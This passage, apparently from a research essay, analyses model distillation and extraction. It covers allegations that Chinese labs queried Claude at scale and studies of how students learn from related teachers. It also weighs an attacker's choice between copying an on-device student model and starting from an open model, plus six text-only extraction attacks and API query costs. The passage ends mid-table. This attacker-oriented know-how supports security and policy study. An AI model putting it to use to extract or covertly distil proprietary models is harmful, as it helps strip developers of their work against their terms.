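| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
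| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

The companies can't be ranked by these numbers because the periods differ too much. The June accusation involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP. That period overlaps with the one for the September count, so the two counts can't be added. SCSP cautions that these are the provider's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

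Many of the exchanges were probably never training data. Anthropic writes that Zhipu had about 3 million exchanges over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot used Claude to answer some of its own customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

The broadest claim comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory in which three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, which they infer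 from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort a company made, and that effort may have added little to its models.

Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after the original R1 and V3, so DeepSeek can only have used them to train later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But in its own report, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's.

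The accused companies have said little in reply to Anthropic. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

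### How much the queries contributed

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's February post within a day. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model as large as its own, but he thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve a model noticeably. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated their total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to what these companies' models could do.

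*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another American think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from Lambert's estimate. It compares his figure with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS also argues that companies in a competitive market wouldn't spend this much on distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but companies would also pay for a modest improvement.

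Several researchers think the improvement is modest because of where it comes in training. Beren (2026), drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models, explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled text mostly provides a "cold start", a first set of worked examples that gets reinforcement learning going. The large gains come afterwards, when the model practises on its own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. A laboratory without distilled text can instead sample many answers from its own model and fine-tune on the correct ones, but this takes more computing power.

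In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, but he thinks it can still help a laboratory enter a field where it is far behind, such as research physics. He also disagrees with the agencies about Kimi K3, arguing that Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced it much.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Some companies may also rely on it more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would hurt independent laboratories most and large technology companies less.

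Outsiders can't determine how much a model gained from distilled data. CNAS points out that a proper test would train the same base model twice, with and without that data, and that an analyst has neither the model nor the data. The two runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmarks can't replace the test, because a company that concentrated on mathematics and coding would show the same pattern of strengths as one that had distilled those abilities from another model.

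The doubters and the accusers agree that the answers are used to train a model the company already has. The doubters also think most of the finished model's ability comes from that starting model and from training on its own attempts. Both points are reasons to start from the strongest base available.

### What a phone-sized student would offer these companies

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a finished model is the same size as its starting model. R1 therefore started from a model with 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times the size of AFM 3 Core. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and MiniMax's M2 about 230 billion. Alibaba pretrains its own Qwen models in many sizes, some below a billion parameters. The accusers say that Zhipu's GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo and StepFun's Step benefited, but they don't identify outside starting weights for any of them.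 They don't name a specific model at SenseTime.

A company with a large base model gains little by starting from a phone model, whatever the phone model learned from its teacher. If it wants a small model, it would do better to train its large model on the API's answers and then distil the large model into a small one, as DeepSeek did with R1. Because it owns the teacher in the second step, it can use on-policy distillation even if the original API returned only text.

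Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a model taken from a device, and the agencies' summary of the campaigns describes only queries to hosted models. GPT-4 Nano and Nano Banana, which are on the agencies' lists of teachers, both run on servers, despite having names similar to Gemini Nano's. The lists also include GPT-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights that Moonshot allegedly used as a teacher. Toner discusses the theft of weights as a separate threat to the largest models, and doesn't consider an attacker who steals a small student and then queries its teacher.

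This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a provider sees the prompts it receives but usually can't see which weights the attacker trains on the answers. Anthropic saw more in some cases. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic might have noticed an extracted model there, though it had no particular reason to look for one.

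Whether to start from an extracted student therefore matters mainly to developers who can't afford to train or run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A large laboratory with access to the teacher's log-probabilities might still want the student as a reference for the teacher's style.

### Open models that may already be students

If the accusations are true, there is also less difference between the two starting models. Anthropic writes that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Someone who downloads a recent Qwen model and trains it on Claude's answers may therefore be starting from a model that has already learned from Claude, without extracting anything from a device.

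Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, the lower end of Lambert's assumption. That is close to the roughly 1.4 trillion Apple used to distil its 2025 on-device model. The amount used for training was probably much smaller, since some of the exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic does not say how Alibaba divided the data among versions or which sizes of Qwen were trained on it, so an attacker who wants to start from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can't assume that it was trained on Claude's answers.

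Lambert explains that some Chinese models call themselves Claude because their fine-tuning data contained Claude's reasoning. Training on web pages full of Claude's answers could have a similar effect, so the wrong name doesn't prove that a model's developer queried Claude's API.

The same overlap exists outside China. According to Interconnects, when an OpenAI lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly". CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's open releases. An open model can therefore be distilled from Claude or GPT through one or two intermediate models, even if its developer never paid for an answer from either.

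How far this narrows the gap depends on the teacher. No shipped student of Claude is known, so an open model may be the closest available starting point for an attacker who targets Claude. AFM 3 very probably learned directly from Gemini's outputs. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also used Gemini models as teachers, but they list Claude models for all three companies and GPT models for DeepSeek and Moonshot as well. A student of several teachers has presumably picked up less of Gemini's style than a student of Gemini alone, and Gemma may be closer to Gemini than any of the three companies' models.

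Earlier exposure to text from American models also doesn't guarantee that a model will write like them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B lost more than half its score on competitive programming when they trained it on text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Any American text Qwen3 had already seen had not made that teacher's style familiar. Those results predate the versions of Qwen that Anthropic names, and a more recent Qwen model might learn better from Claude's answers than Qwen3 did from OpenAI's. If so, the extracted student's query ratio would move closer to 1, because the open model would also start with some of the learning already done.

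## Whether a student already taught by the teacher has more to gain

A model that has already learned from a teacher should learn more easily from that teacher's further outputs, but it may also have less left to learn. Researchers have found both effects. Which is stronger seems to depend on whether the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover.

### Compatible habits and new abilities

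In mathematics, as Li and colleagues found, on-policy distillation needs compatible thinking patterns and a teacher with abilities that are new to the student. They measure compatibility with the overlap ratio. At each position $t$ in a text the student has written, they take the $k$ tokens that the student rates most likely, $S_t^{q}$, and the $k$ tokens that the teacher rates most likely, $S_t^{p}$, and work out what share of the tokens appears in both lists:

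$$\text{overlap ratio} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t^{q} \cap S_t^{p}|}{k}\right]$$

They normally set $k$ to 16, so a ratio of 75% means that the models share 12 of their 16 most likely tokens on average. In one successful run, the ratio rose from about 72% to more than 91%. The shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the probability in both models, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all 16 of the student's most likely tokens. On-policy distillation mostly shifts probability among tokens that are already likely in both models, which suits a student that starts out close to its teacher.

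Li and colleagues tested whether a teacher must offer abilities that are new to the student. They used two of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, with the 1.5B model as the student and the 7B model as the teacher. The teacher scored much higher than the student but barely improved it. The student improved much more when they switched the teacher to Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is the same 7B model after further reinforcement learning. A pair of Qwen3 teachers showed the same pattern.

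Their explanation is that the 1.5B and 7B models had learned similar behaviour from the same data, each as well as its size allowed. The 7B model's higher score reflected a better fit to data the student had already learned from.

Li and colleagues also distilled a model from its own earlier version. The student was JustRL-1.5B, which is DeepSeek's 1.5B model after further reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the DeepSeek model before that training. The student fell back almost exactly to its level before the reinforcement learning. When they used DeepSeek's 7B model as the teacher instead, the student declined to about the same level along almost the same path, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. An attacker who improves an extracted student through reinforcement learning and then returns to on-policy distillation from its old teacher could lose the improvement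 in the same way.

The failed pairing may exaggerate how quickly a student stops gaining from its teacher. The 7B model had never taught the 1.5B model. Both were distilled from R1, and further distillation from R1 might still have improved the 1.5B model a lot. An attacker with an extracted student would be distilling from that student's original teacher again.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that situation. They had Qwen3-4B answer about 200,000 mathematics prompts, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the answers, and then continued with on-policy distillation from the same teacher on about 30,000 other prompts. The fine-tuned student did better than one distilled on-policy directly from the base model, and it stayed ahead to the end. It also began on-policy distillation with much higher overlap with the teacher.

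Training a student on a teacher's answers can therefore prepare it to learn more from that teacher. But the prepared student had also seen 200,000 more answers, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. The experiment also shows how an attacker could prepare an open model in the same way. The 200,000 answers would cost $2,000 at the hypothetical price of one cent per query.

### Learning from a teacher that gets the answer wrong

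A teacher that has been trained further can solve more problems, so its student might just be learning better solutions. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two sets of training problems. One set of 7,000 mathematics problems contained only problems that both of a student's teachers had solved in a single attempt, and the other contained only problems that both had failed. The table shows each student's average gain in points over six competition tests.

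| Student | Teacher | Gain from problems both teachers solved | Gain from problems both teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B | DeepSeek's 7B, same recipe | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B, further trained | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B, same recipe | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on mathematics | +13.4 | +13.7 |

The further-trained teachers helped even on problems they couldn't solve, while the others helped little even on problems they could. Size didn't explain the difference either, since JustRL-1.5B is no bigger than its student. The further training had added a general way of working on problems. In a separate run, a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on programming instead of mathematics still raised Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics scores by 8.8 points.

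Yang, Tang and colleagues think that part of what the student learns is the teacher's entropy at each position, which is high where several next tokens are plausible and low where one is much more likely than the rest. They altered a teacher so that it kept the student's own ranking of the tokens but took its entropy at each position from JustRL-1.5B. The ranking gave the student nothing new to learn, but the student still gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 from the real JustRL-1.5B after the same amount of training.

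One of their findings seems to contradict the idea that closeness helps. They measured agreement by how closely the student's and teacher's entropies rose and fell together before training, and students gained most from the teachers they agreed with least. Across ten pairings, the rank correlation between disagreement and gain was 0.98. A low overlap ratio also tended to go with larger gains, but the confidence interval for that included zero.

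The two studies may have measured different kinds of distance between student and teacher. Many of the pairings in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* were of closely related models, so the student and teacher probably disagreed mainly where the teacher had learned more. Li and colleagues compared two teachers of similar strength, so the disagreement between student and teacher probably came more from style. CompassOPD uses the same distinction, subtracting a model family's habits and keeping the gain in ability. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the best teacher as one whose reasoning is advanced but also "bridgeable" for the student. An extracted student would have the most to gain from a teacher that shares its habits but has learned more since the extraction.

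An attacker might try to save queries by training only on problems the copy can't yet solve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Correcting or Continuing?*, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the main teacher, on 904 problems that the student solved at most three times in four. None of their eight main set-ups improved the student. Most of the evidence comes from a test with 30 problems, and three runs of one set-up gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

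They suspect that when the teacher scores text that already contains a mistake, it reinforces the mistake. The choice of teacher may matter more. Qwen3-4B was also a same-recipe teacher in Li and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-1.7B gained little from it on ordinary problems. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, a further-trained teacher produced its largest gains on problems that the teacher itself had failed, many of which the student had presumably failed too.

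### Skills and facts

A teacher can have better skills than its student and also know facts the student lacks. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two in an artificial world. Each fact was a random table that gives a digit for every pair of digits, so a model could know an entry only by learning it. They taught a student 20 of the 25 tables. The student also learned to chain lookups, as in $((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$, where each step uses the previous result. It did not learn branching calculations such as $(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$, which require holding one result while working out another.

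Tang and Yang then made four teachers from copies of this student. One learned the five missing tables, one learned branching, one learned both, and one was left unchanged. They distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the student using reverse KL, the usual objective in on-policy distillation, and repeated the procedure with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

The branching skill transferred well to students. Those taught by the branching teacher solved 79.1% of calculations with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students of the unchanged teacher. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables and 0.5% of chains that used them throughout.

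They found a similar split outside the artificial world. A version of Qwen3-4B that had learned the answers to 809 questions about 2026 scored 84.6% on them. After on-policy distillation from this model on the same questions, the student scored 9.6%, slightly below its initial 11.3%. A mathematics teacher raised the same student's score on new competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%.

The direction of the KL divergence explains most of the trouble with facts. Let $z_v$ be the score a student gives token $v$ before converting its scores to probabilities. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the two objectives push that score with these gradients:

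$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_v} = q(v) - p(v), \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = q(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

The second expression, for reverse KL, is multiplied by the student's probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.01. Forward KL pushes the student towards the right token with a strength of 0.98, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.09. A student that was never trained on a fact gives the right answer very little probability, so reverse KL barely teaches the student that fact.

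When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the missing tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference. Training on text sampled from a teacher estimates forward KL, so an attacker who gets only the teacher's text loses little by not being able to use on-policy distillation to teach the student facts. This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that LLaMA models did better on factual questions after training on 6,000 short questions and answers from ChatGPT.

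A phone model lacks many facts that its teacher knows, so it can still learn from the teacher even if the teacher hasn't changed. But arbitrary facts can't be inferred from one another, so the attacker would have to query the teacher about each one. The copy's earlier training by the teacher gives it no obvious advantage in learning them. An open model that absorbed more facts in pretraining would need fewer of these queries.

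### Starting models that had lessons first

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide more general evidence on already fine-tuned students in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*. They distilled the same teacher into two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one raw and one fine-tuned on instructions and answers, using 10,000 to 939,000 examples. The fine-tuned student did better at most data sizes, but its lead shrank as the data grew, and with all 939,000 examples the two performed almost equally well.

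This supports the idea that earlier training makes later training more effective, at least while data is scarce. It is weaker evidence for favoring an extracted student over an open model. The fine-tuned version had gone through the examples twice before distillation began, so it received more training in total. An attacker who chooses an open model can also usually download a fine-tuned version, so both attackers would have this advantage.

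The same experiments show that a student can stop gaining from a teacher that still outscores it. The teacher was a 70B Llama model fine-tuned on the same examples as the student. With 10,000 examples, the 8B student averaged 44.7 with distillation and 42.6 with fine-tuning alone. With the full set, distillation added nothing, and the student stayed at 51.5 while its teacher scored 66.4. When Liu and colleagues brought in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a stronger model with broader training, the student's average rose by about four points.

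*RELAY* (2026) describes a similar plateau in a setting where only the teacher has access to the grading criteria. The student stopped getting closer to the teacher, and its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning stopped growing, even though the teacher still scored more than twice as high as the student. Removing the teacher at that point worked better than keeping it. An extracted student may already have reached such a plateau when the attacker copies it.

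Two sets of Qwen3 results also suggest that a well-taught student has less to gain. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Qwen3-8B raised the finished Qwen3-1.7B's score by only 2.3 points. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the same teacher raised the score of a Qwen3-1.7B that had only been pretrained from 29.4% to 44.0%. The tests differed, and a model with only pretraining has more basics to learn, so the size of the contrast means little.

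*Solving Without Stopping* also comes closest to testing directly whether earlier training on the same teacher's solutions helps. Before on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, each student learned to reason at length from either 1,524 solutions by Qwen3-8B itself or 5,878 shorter ones from a public dataset. The two sets contained similar amounts of text, at roughly 7 million and 9 million tokens. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests before and after distillation.

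| Student | Started with public solutions | Started with the teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.2% → 65.1% | 33.0% → 64.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8% → 39.2% | 12.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.8% → 29.4% | 5.5% → 26.2% |

The students that had learned from the teacher gained far more, but only because they started lower. The two larger ones finished level with their counterparts, and the smallest finished three points behind. The scores for the two smaller students also overstate the benefit of the teacher's solutions, because after learning from those solutions, neither student ever finished an answer within the limit. They kept proposing new answers, more than 150 per attempt on average, and the scoring accepted an attempt if any of them was right.

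If the same held for an extracted student, its earlier training from the teacher would give it no lasting advantage. But 1,524 solutions is a tiny amount of training data compared with what a developer can afford. Also, all the students were Qwen3 models, so even those that started with public solutions were already closely related to the teacher.

The same experiments suggest that what a starting model can already solve matters more than which model taught it. For every size, test and starting point, the distilled student's success rate in a single attempt never exceeded the share of problems that its starting model could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. This limit isn't universal, because Tang and Yang's students learned a branching skill that they had almost never managed before. But their teachers had been trained on exactly that skill until they were nearly perfect, and a general-purpose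 teacher may not have had such training in the skill an attacker wants.

Finished models can also be awkward to train further, as Huang and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. *GIFT* (2026) describes a workaround from earlier research: training the base model, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished one. An attacker can do this with an open model if its developer has published both versions, but copying a phone model provides only the finished version.

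### The same teacher or its successor

No experiment has tested any of this on a student model shipped on a device. The existing experiments used open models as teachers, mostly from the student's own family, and tested the students largely on mathematics. Most of the training also relied on the teacher's probabilities. Any conclusions about an attacker are therefore inferences.

If the API still serves the model that taught the shipped student, the extracted student probably has little more to gain in skills that the developer taught thoroughly. It starts ahead of an open model, but the open model can learn those skills through paid API queries and may catch up. The extracted student would then need fewer queries than the open model to reach modest target scores (a query ratio below 1), but its final score would be little or no higher.

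The student could still gain a lot from the teacher in skills that the student's developer left out. Apple tells app developers to avoid using its on-device model for mathematics and code, so Gemini is probably far better at both than AFM 3, despite what AFM 3 has already learned from it. In those subjects, the extracted student might have plenty left to learn and also benefit from its familiarity with Gemini, but its weak starting ability could outweigh that benefit.

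The attacker has more to gain if the API now serves a successor with new abilities. Neither the extracted student nor the open model has learned those abilities, but the extracted student has already learned the teacher's habits, which is an advantage if the successor has kept them. This case most favours copying the student, and it resembles the experiments in which further reinforcement learning turned an ineffective teacher into a good one.

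A successor is most likely to keep its predecessor's habits if the provider made it by training the same model further. If the provider pretrained a new model, the old student may no longer be closely related to it, as happened between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Providers don't always disclose which they did, and a new version number doesn't show it. An attacker with a student of last year's model could therefore have either the best possible starting point for this year's API or just another small model with somewhat outdated habits.

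## What the API returns and how many queries an attacker can make

Most of the evidence that a student learns better from a closely related teacher comes from experiments in which the teacher scored text the student had written. Researchers could do this because they ran open models on their own machines. In late 2026, an attacker who buys answers through an API from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic usually gets only finished text. The attacker also pays for each answer, so a head start that reduces the number of queries saves what those queries would have cost.

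### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

Some of OpenAI's older models return log-probabilities. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position in GPT-4.1 nano's output. OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities for its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error that developers can expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." That thread's title suggests that at least one developer had been getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.2, so OpenAI may not have applied the rule consistently.

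OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in October 2026, but GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down that month. An attacker who wants probabilities from OpenAI may therefore have to use a much weaker teacher than GPT-6.

Anthropic's API appears to return no log-probabilities. Developers can call Claude through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and the Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Google's position is less clear. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed, and was told that Gemini did not yet support them through the OpenAI-style interface. Google's own interface and newer Gemini models may differ.

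None of the three companies is known to score customer-supplied text with its current frontier models. The log-probabilities in the GPT-4.1 nano example describe the model's own output. Some APIs used to let customers write the start of an answer and have the model continue it, which would at least show how a teacher continues a student's half-finished solution. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, the model rejects such requests.

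The companies also hold back their models' reasoning. Interconnects notes that OpenAI doesn't expose it by default and that Google showed Gemini's reasoning at first but quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation. The s1 experiment, which trained a student on Gemini's full reasoning, relied on access that Google later withdrew. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that customers get either a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, or no reasoning at all. Anthropic still charges for every token of the original reasoning.

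| Provider | Log-probabilities of the model's own output | Scores for text the customer supplies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 per position from GPT-4.1 nano; generally none from reasoning models | None known | Hidden by default |
| Google | None through the OpenAI-style interface, as of Gemini 2.0 Flash; otherwise unclear | None known | Hidden, though Gemini once showed it |
| Anthropic | None | None known | Summary or nothing |

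### Which benefits of closeness survive

An attacker with text-only access can't use on-policy distillation, and so loses benefits that include the advantage Li and colleagues found for students whose likely tokens overlap with the teacher's, and the gains from copying a teacher's entropy. CompassOPD also needs the teacher's scores, so the attacker can't use the extracted model as a point of comparison either.

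If the API returned the teacher's 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities, it would restore part of this. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the tokens that both models ranked in their top 16 held almost all the probability, so 20 tokens per position could describe most of a teacher's distribution. The attacker could train on these probabilities instead of on a single sampled word. A student with the teacher's vocabulary could use them directly, as Core Advanced could if its tokenizer matches that of the Gemini model Google sells. But the probabilities would still cover only text the teacher wrote, not the student's mistakes.

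Other benefits need only text. An extracted student should start with a lower loss on the teacher's answers, and it may have less of its own style to unlearn. Huang and colleagues found signs of this with text alone, but in the grid of 11 teachers and five students, also text-only, having the same developer for teacher and student added less than a point. An extracted student may therefore still help an attacker who gets only text, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

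Both experiments used full reasoning from open models. A Claude customer receives the final answer and perhaps another model's summary of the reasoning. Familiarity with Claude's style would help with the answer but might not with the summary. How much this matters for Gemini depends on what Google returns in place of the reasoning it hides.

Hidden reasoning could also make an extracted student more valuable. A developer can train its own student on reasoning that it never sells, and someone who copies the student gets whatever it learned from that reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Nobody outside Apple and Google knows whether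 the Gemini outputs used to refine AFM 3 included full reasoning. Apple advises against using its model for logic and mathematics, which suggests that the model didn't retain much of any such reasoning.

### Six attacks that use only text

Attackers have tried to recover some of the advantages of on-policy distillation without the teacher's scores. In these methods, the student writes its own answers, and training compares them with the teacher's answers to the same prompts. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three of these methods and three that only imitate the teacher's text (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*).

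The simplest of the six, SeqKD, is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Model Leeching puts prompts into templates and keeps only the part of the reply that answers the question. QEDKS generates more questions from a few seed questions, including follow-ups to the teacher's replies. SODA, LoRD and GAD also use the student's own answers. SODA first trains with SeqKD, then teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. LoRD repeatedly compares the teacher's answer with two candidates from the student. GAD trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student when that model misclassifies the student's answer as the teacher's.

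The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four in five prompts in the main pool came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets. Accuracy in the table is an average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Fidelity measures how similar the student's answers are to the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated sentences score about 0.

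| Attack | Accuracy with 100 queries | With 1,000 | With 10,000 | Fidelity with 100 queries | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| LoRD | not tested | 57.4% | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | not tested |
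| GAD | not tested | 55.8% | not tested | not tested | 0.15 | not tested |

With 10,000 queries instead of 100, SODA scored about half a point higher, and the other three attacks scored slightly or clearly lower. Liu, Zhao and colleagues give no score for the untrained student, but SeqKD used 32 examples for each update, so 100 queries allowed only about three updates to the weights. The scores in the first column are therefore probably close to the untrained student's. On these tests, 10,000 answers from a much larger teacher do not seem to have improved an already competent small model.

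This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' results for broad imitation, but extra queries may still help with a narrower aim, such as mathematics. Training settings may also explain some of the decline. Liu, Zhao and colleagues kept each attack's settings fixed as the number of queries grew, and at 10,000 queries the share of repeated four-token sequences in the SeqKD student's answers had risen from 12% to about 46%.

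The methods that used the student's own writing did not reliably beat plain imitation. With 1,000 queries, SODA matched SeqKD almost exactly, while LoRD was nearly four points behind and GAD more than five. GAD had the best score on grade-school arithmetic, at 86.1%, but scored only 35.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which SeqKD scored 58.6%. If these methods are the best replacement for a teacher's scores, an attacker with text-only access can't rely on recovering the benefit of those scores.

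The student always came from the same model family as the teacher, so the experiments don't show whether a closely related student does better. Liu, Zhao and colleagues switched from a Llama teacher and student to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for the tests of defences. They could have tested whether relatedness matters by also training each student on the other teacher's answers.

Changing the pair of models did affect which attack worked best. QEDKS trailed SeqKD by two points with the Llama models but led it by almost six with the Qwen models. The Qwen student had only been pretrained, and QEDKS used a learning rate ten times higher and went through the data twice, so it may have given the student more of the training it needed. The starting weights evidently affect what an attacker gets from 1,000 queries, but the reasons may have little to do with model family.

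### When querying is worth paying for

An attacker has a reason to extract a model only if doing so costs less than getting an equally good one some other way. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, examined this assumption for classifiers. Suppose the developer collects $n$ examples at a cost of $c$ each and pays $l$ to label each one, while the attacker uses $n_a$ examples at costs $c_a$ and $l_a$. The attack saves money if

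$$n_a\,(l_a + c_a) < n\,(l + c)$$

Labeling the 60,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10 by hand would cost about $2,400. One attack generates its own images but makes 20 million queries, so it costs more than hand labeling if the price per query is above $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to 80 cents per query and still break even.

Shafran and colleagues found that having data similar to the victim's training data mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. An attacker with such data was mostly using the victim to label it, and other ways of labelling might be cheaper. They concluded that people often exaggerate the practical threat of model extraction.

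Their conclusion applies only partly to language models. A frontier model's worked solution contains far more information than a label, and paying experts to write 800,000 of them would be very expensive. But an attacker can also have an open reasoning model write the solutions, as the s1 team did when they switched from Gemini to DeepSeek-R1. Paying for a closed teacher makes sense only where it can do something that open models can't, and closeness to that teacher is useful only in those cases.

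The same kind of inequality applies to the choice of starting model. Let $E$ be the extra cost of copying a student off a device and making it trainable, $N_{\text{open}}$ the number of queries that an open model would need to reach the target score, $R$ the query ratio and $k$ the price of a query. If the two routes otherwise cost the same, the extracted student is cheaper when

$$(1 - R)\,N_{\text{open}}\,k > E$$

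### The bill at 2026 prices

Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 costs half as much for each. Take a prompt of 200 tokens and a short answer of 1,500, close to the limit of 1,536 that Liu, Zhao and colleagues set for their teachers. On Opus 5, that query costs

$$200 \times \frac{\$5}{10^6} + 1{,}500 \times \frac{\$25}{10^6} = \$0.0385$$

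A difficult problem might take 10,000 output tokens, including reasoning, which would cost about 50 cents on Fable 5. The table uses these two cases as its low and high estimates. Its rows match the number of examples used to train s1 and Alpaca and to distil R1 into smaller models. The savings are based on an invented query ratio of 0.75.

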